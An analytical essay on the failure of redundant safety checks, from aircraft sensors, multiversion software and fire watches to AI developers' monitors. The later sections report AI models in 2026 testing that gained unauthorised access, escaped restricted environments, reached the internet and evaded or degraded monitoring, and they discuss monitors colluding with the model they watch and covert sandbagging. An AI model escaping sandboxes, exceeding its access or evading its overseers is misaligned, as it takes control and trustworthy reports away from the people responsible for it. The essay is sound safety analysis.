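On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. It had three angle-of-attack sensors. Albright, whose case study quotes the French investigation report at length, writes that workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft three days earlier without protecting the sensors. Water got into at least two of them. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that heaters keep ice off the outer vanes, but nothing heats the inside of the sensors.

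At cruising altitude the water froze, and sensors 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal values for cruise. The aircraft's monitoring gave no warning because the sensors had stuck at almost the same time and angle.

The crew later slowed the aircraft to check the automatic protection against stalling. The protection did not intervene as they expected, because the frozen readings never rose. Sensor 3, which was still working, set off the stall warning. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up, and the captain could not keep the nose down when he applied full power. The crew had improvised the check at about 4,000 feet, far lower than the manufacturer's manual specified, so they had little height in which to recover.

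The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German investigation authority, on an incident involving an Airbus A321 explains how two wrong sensors can prevail over a correct one. The flight computers average the angles measured by the three sensors and reject any sensor that differs too much from the average. Unless sensor 1 or sensor 2 has been rejected, the computers use only those two for further calculations.

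Suppose the true angle is 16 degrees and two of the three sensors have frozen at 4. The average is 8 degrees, which is 4 degrees from the frozen readings and 8 from the correct one. When two sensors agree, the third is always twice as far from the average as they are. If the A320 used the same logic, sensor 3 could not have triggered the protection, even before the computers rejected it.

In the A321 incident on 5 November 2014, two sensors froze during the climb from Bilbao with 109 people on board. This time the protection acted when it shouldn't have. It intervenes at a smaller angle as an aircraft flies faster, and that angle eventually fell below the frozen reading. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the captain stopped the descent by pulling hard on his sidestick.

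A failure message then identified sensor 3 as faulty, although it was the only one giving correct readings. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed its data. The crew did so, but nothing changed. The technicians then looked at the values from all three sensors and realised that the other two sensors might have frozen. When the crew switched off the unit for one of those two, the flight computers turned off the protection and the aircraft flew normally again.

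Regulators have since dealt with several shared causes. EASA's *AD 2012-0236R1* (2012) warns that a fault in certain sensors from one manufacturer could affect several of them on the same aircraft at once. A rule summarised by the US Department of Transportation requires the A320 family to have new computers or software that can better detect blocked sensors, including when more than one is blocked at a time.

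At Perpignan, one check picked up the fault. The aircraft estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. The results didn't match, so a cockpit screen displayed a message telling the crew to check the weight, but they didn't notice it. The fuel calculation was a more useful check on the frozen sensors than a third identical sensor, because water in a sensor could not affect it.

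### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so running two copies gives no protection against them. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed having separate teams write different programs for the same task and taking the majority result. If the teams made independent mistakes, two programs would rarely be wrong at the same time.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs.

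The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07 percent. If the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on no more than about 170 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once, and Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption of independence.

Voting still helped. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three of the programs failed, on average, about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed several hundred times less often than a single program.

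Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 why even programmers who never speak to each other may produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Then, across all inputs:

P(two programs both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and programs fail on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1 percent of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million, but these two would both fail on 100 in a million. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later showed that teams using deliberately different methods could produce programs that fail together less often than independent ones would, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Designers can aim for this but can't assume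 they have achieved it.

The experiment's main critics were Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues in Los Angeles, who had developed the multi-program method. They objected that students had written the programs, that 200 tests were too few, and that the experiment lacked the rules they recommended for keeping teams from repeating each other's mistakes. An industrial project would have removed many of the faults before the programs went into use.

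Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not claimed that the method was useless. The reply seems right. Their result shows that designers can't take independence for granted, but the 19-fold improvement may not apply to professional software.

### When one AI model checks another

AI developers face a similar problem when they use one model to monitor another. Most large models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers often train them by similar methods.

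Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

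In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' errors became more alike as the models improved. Models used to judge other models' answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy.

Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and relied heavily on multiple-choice questions. Choosing the same wrong answer is also different from overlooking the same misbehaviour. The results give reason to expect that monitors will miss some of the same misbehaviour, but they don't show how often this happens.

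A developer can directly measure how often two monitors miss the same misbehaviour by testing both on known cases. Suppose each monitor misses 20 percent of the cases. If their misses are independent, 4 percent of cases will get past both, but if the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, 10 percent will. Telling these apart reliably would take several hundred test cases, because 100 would produce only about 4 or 10 joint misses.

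Monitors that read the same input can also share a blind spot. If a model leaves a step out of its chain of thought, every monitor that reads only the chain of thought, whoever built it, lacks the same evidence. A second monitor adds more if it checks the model's actions or the network traffic than if it reads the same text.

A shared failure might even be deliberate. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues considered a model that tries to slip harmful code past a monitor that is a copy of itself. The copy might let the code through on purpose. They also tested a monitor they trusted not to collude, a weaker and older model. A weaker model understands less, so a developer may have to choose between a more capable monitor and one that is less likely to collude.

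### What checks the last alarm?

A second alarm that watches the first can also fail, and so can a third that watches the second. Each added alarm does reduce the chance that all of them are dead at once, quickly at first. If an alarm is dead 0.9 percent of the time, and so is an independent monitor that would report its failure, both are dead only about 0.01 percent of the time. But if a tenth of failures come from a cause that disables the devices together, further monitors of the same kind add little except more equipment to maintain and more false alarms.

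Adding a check that fails for different reasons is more useful, such as the weight calculation at Perpignan or the comparison of tank level with filling data at Buncefield. But somebody has to anticipate the shared causes of failure, and may overlook one. Two alarms with different sensors and separate power supplies, for example, may still depend on the same technician. The check also has to warn people in a form they will notice, which the weight message at Perpignan did not.

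Designers can also make the system go to a safe state when a check is missing. At Buncefield, they could have made the valves stay open only while the test lever was in its working position. A technician who left the lever down would then have stopped the delivery, and somebody would have come to find out why, so that fault would not have needed another monitor. This doesn't work where stopping is dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight. Frequent stops also tempt people to bypass the protection. And a fault can imitate the signal that means all is well, as stray pulses did before the Washington train collision in 2009.

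People still have to test the whole chain on a schedule, from a realistic event to the response. A test can reveal a fault in any of the monitors without adding another monitor, but a fault can last until the next test, and the test may miss some faults or cause new ones. People also forget tests or carry them out badly, so somebody has to check that they are done properly. Auditors did visit Buncefield, but according to the Competent Authority, they checked whether safety systems were in place, not whether anybody used them or whether they worked.

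## What should happen once an alarm is known to be out or weakened?

Once people know that an alarm is out, they can stop the activity it protects, restrict it, have somebody watch in its place, or carry on with a warning and a deadline for the repair. FirstEnergy's operators could not make this choice in 2003, because the computer staff who knew about the failed servers did not tell them.

### The price of carrying on

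The best choice depends on what it costs to stop, how fast the hazard develops, and whether people can keep watch instead. In an invented example, welding in a workshop starts a fire once in 100,000 hours on average, and an early warning would prevent £5 million of damage. Welding without an alarm therefore costs £50 an hour in expected damage. A guard costs £20 an hour and notices 90 percent of the fires he reaches within 10 minutes, after which it is too late to prevent the damage. If he comes round every 30 minutes, he reaches only a third of fires in time.

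| What the owner does | Fires found in time | Expected cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on with no guard | 0% | £50 |
| Posts a guard who passes every 30 minutes | 30% | £55 |
| Posts a guard who passes every 10 minutes | 90% | £25 |
| Allows only welding with a fifth of the risk, no guard | 0% | £10 plus some lost work |
| Stops welding | No fires | All the lost work |

The guard who patrols every half hour costs more than he saves, although he would do as well as the one who patrols more often if fires took half an hour to get out of control. The owner should pay for the more frequent patrol if an hour of welding earns £200, but it is cheaper to send the welder home if only odd jobs worth £15 an hour remain.

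The calculation leaves out injuries. It also assumes that the owner knows the risk. Most owners know their lost earnings precisely but can only guess at the chance of a fire, and an owner with an order to finish will probably guess too low. Regulators therefore have good reason to set limits in advance, as they do for aircraft and buildings.

### Flying with broken equipment

An airliner has so much equipment that grounding it for every fault would be impractical. Regulators therefore approve a master minimum equipment list for each type of aircraft, which names the items that may be out of order on a flight and the conditions that apply. Each airline writes its own list, which must be at least as strict. Any safety-related equipment not on the list must work.

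The conditions may include an extra check by technicians or a different procedure for the pilots. Staff also put a label in the cockpit so that the next crew knows about the fault. American and European lists sort items into four categories by how long the airline has to repair them, not counting the day the fault was recorded.

| Category | Repair deadline | Share of a year, if used in full once |
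|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | Varies |
| B | 3 days | 0.8% |
| C | 10 days | 2.7% |
| D | 120 days | 33% |

An aircraft that goes without a piece of equipment for three days once a year lacks it about 0.8 percent of the time. The gas alarm with a complete yearly test had failed unnoticed for a similar share of the time, 0.9 percent. The aircraft's outage is safer because the crew knows about it and can take precautions.

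The lists are weak because they cover the broken item but not the cause of the fault. Spanair's technicians followed the list in 2008 when they released the aircraft without its probe heater, although the heater's behaviour was a possible sign of trouble in the take-off warning. Two faults that are each acceptable alone may also be dangerous together, so a captain can refuse an aircraft even if the list permits the flight.

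### The fire watch

In the United States, the National Fire Protection Association's *Life Safety Code* requires a building's owner to notify the authorities if a required fire alarm is out of service for more than 4 hours in a 24-hour period. The owner must also either evacuate the building or post a fire watch in the unprotected areas until the alarm works again. The threshold for sprinklers is 10 hours.

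A fire watch consists of people who patrol the building looking for fires. Under the International Fire Code, another American model code, patrolling must be their only duty, and they must have a way to call the fire department. The ban on other duties makes sense because people in the complacency experiments overlooked far more faults when they had other work to do.

Local authorities usually decide how often the patrol comes round, and intervals of 30 minutes or an hour are common. If a fire has to be found within 10 minutes, even a perfectly attentive hourly patrol would find only one fire in six in time. The patrol is still useful against slow fires, and its members can wake people and lead them out.

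A fixed limit also fails to cover repeated shorter outages. An alarm that was off for 3 hours and 50 minutes every day would never exceed a four-hour limit, but it would be off 16 percent of the time.

The guard can fail silently too, for example by falling asleep. Some owners therefore make guards scan a tag at each point on the route, which works like a heartbeat signal. The scans show that the guard walked the route, but he may not have looked for problems along the way.

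### The power cut in Madrid

On 28 April 2025 a power cut hit Spain and Portugal during the Madrid Open tennis tournament. ATP Tour's *Play cancelled for the day in Madrid due to power outage* (2025) reports that the electricity failed at 12:34, which disabled the electronic line calling. On the main court, a camera was left hanging above the players, and the match stopped.

On another court, Mirra Andreeva was down 15–40 while serving for the match against Yuliia Starodubtseva. According to WTA's *Still seeing it, still calling it* (2025), the umpire agreed to call the lines, and Andreeva won the game and the match. She said in WTA's *'Happy that they put me first'* (2025) that she had expected to have to wait for the power to return if the score reached 5–5. The organisers later cancelled the rest of the day's play.

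The officials could make a different choice on each court because everyone knew the system was off. At Wimbledon two months later, the umpire did not know it was off, so he could not properly take over. The Madrid umpire also had the advantage of a nearly finished match and a clay court, where a ball leaves a mark that the umpire can climb down and inspect.

One umpire could hardly have called every line on every court for the rest of the tournament. Electronic line calling is now compulsory at all ATP events, so tournaments no longer keep line judges available, and umpires get less practice at close calls. Andreeva prefers the electronic system because she finds it easier not to wonder whether a call was right. Her preference is understandable, but as more tournaments drop their line judges, it becomes less realistic to have people call the lines when the power fails.

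### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers can rarely rely on people to keep watch, because their agents work faster than people can read. If a safeguard proves too weak, the main choices are to stop the agents, restrict them or let them carry on.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after employees trying it out saw failures that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI wrote new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole course of work before restoring limited access.

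The Hugging Face breach in July led to much larger pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold.

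OpenAI also required monitoring for all tool-using training runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and later for all tool use by Astra. It estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A company in a hurry might be tempted to cut such a considerable expense.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

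On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's extended monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. If the alert had the highest priority, OpenAI had 30 minutes to clear it or pause the run, so the run should have stopped more than an hour sooner.

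OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. During the 11-day pause, it set teams of agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but there may still be routes they could exploit with more effort.

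OpenAI has also made it faster to stop a model. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a system called Control Room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the shared computing infrastructure, so it doesn't depend on each research team's own shutdown method. But if staff spent most of the September delay deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time.

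On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported another flaw, which agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

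The Tribune reported that by the end of October, monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. For other models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it covered "most workloads". In August OpenAI had required monitoring for all tool-using training runs of models at Sol's level, so "most workloads" may be a slight weakening of that requirement or just a looser description of it. The difference matters because a model about the size of Sol caused most of the damage in July.

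### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, although its tests had shown that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI argued that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring. It had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent text, so it thought the risk might mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also extended its monitoring to all tool use by outside customers.

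Wider monitoring is useful, but it doesn't make a monitor more sensitive. A monitor that covers half of all activity and catches 80 percent of the misbehaviour there catches 40 percent overall. If coverage doubles but sensitivity halves, the total is still 40 percent. And if a monitor catches almost no covert sandbagging, extending it to every customer will still catch almost none of it. Better behaviour is a stronger argument, though some of the evidence for it came from the weakened monitors.

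Davies and Bearman think the release suggests that concern for reputation may not be enough to make developers preserve monitorability. OpenAI's disclosure drew a lot of scrutiny, including from US Senator Chris Van Hollen, who called for a risk assessment. But the safety overview appeared on the day of the release, so critics who learned of the decline from it were too late to influence the decision to release.

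Later that month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI will evidently hold back a model that behaves badly, but neither reason concerned how well people could monitor it.

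An airline that flies with a broken item has a compensating procedure and a repair deadline. OpenAI added a compensating measure for Astra, but its safety overview gives no date by which monitorability should recover and no level below which it would restrict the model. In a policy statement, OpenAI promises to slow or stop systems that it "cannot sufficiently safeguard", without defining "sufficiently". Nobody may yet know how to make such a model easier to monitor, so a repair deadline may be unrealistic. A minimum level of monitorability would be more practical. OpenAI could, for example, withdraw a model's access to sensitive tools if its monitors caught less than a stated share of test sabotage.

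### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in AI models in ways that are hard to foresee.

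OpenAI's proposal treats monitoring as one part of the case. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it calls for live monitoring with high recall, alerts that reach a person on call, and records of the agents' work that nobody can alter. It would also keep a model's chain of thought hidden from the programs that grade the model during training, so that the model does not learn to hide its reasoning. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so it would not have applied to the decision to release Astra.

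IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. This protects against one reviewer's mistake, as a second alarm protects against the failure of the first. But the reviewers all work for a company that wants the run to go ahead, and that pressure could sway all of them. An outside reviewer with a veto would be more independent.

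Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They made the same mistake as a manager who takes an alarm's long silence as proof of safety.

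A useful safety case for a training run would state how much of the model's known misbehaviour the monitor catches, how much of the run it covers, how long staff need to stop the run after an alert, and what result would halt the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was not sure that OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

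### Workarounds that become permanent

All these workarounds let the activity continue, which removes much of the pressure to repair the alarm. In 2004, staff at the Buncefield depot kept using a tank for about three months after learning that its high-level switch did not work.

After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people, many other blocks of flats in England turned out to have dangerous cladding. Their owners hired patrols, called waking watches, to look for fires and rouse the residents. Fire chiefs intended this as a short-term measure, but some patrols continued for years and cost residents hundreds of pounds a month. In December 2020 the government announced a £30 million fund to replace the patrols with alarms.

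A workaround may also get worse with time. A guard on patrol is probably less alert on his two-hundredth quiet night than on his first, and new staff may not know that the patrol was meant to be temporary. If an airline could renew a ten-day repair deadline without limit, it could leave an item unrepaired for years without breaking the rules, so airlines in the United States need the regulator's authorisation to extend these deadlines.

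A deadline is safest when it stops the activity if nobody acts. OpenAI's September proposal would automatically pause a training run if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. When a monitor is weakened, the company could similarly let its approval of the model expire after three months unless new tests justified renewing it.
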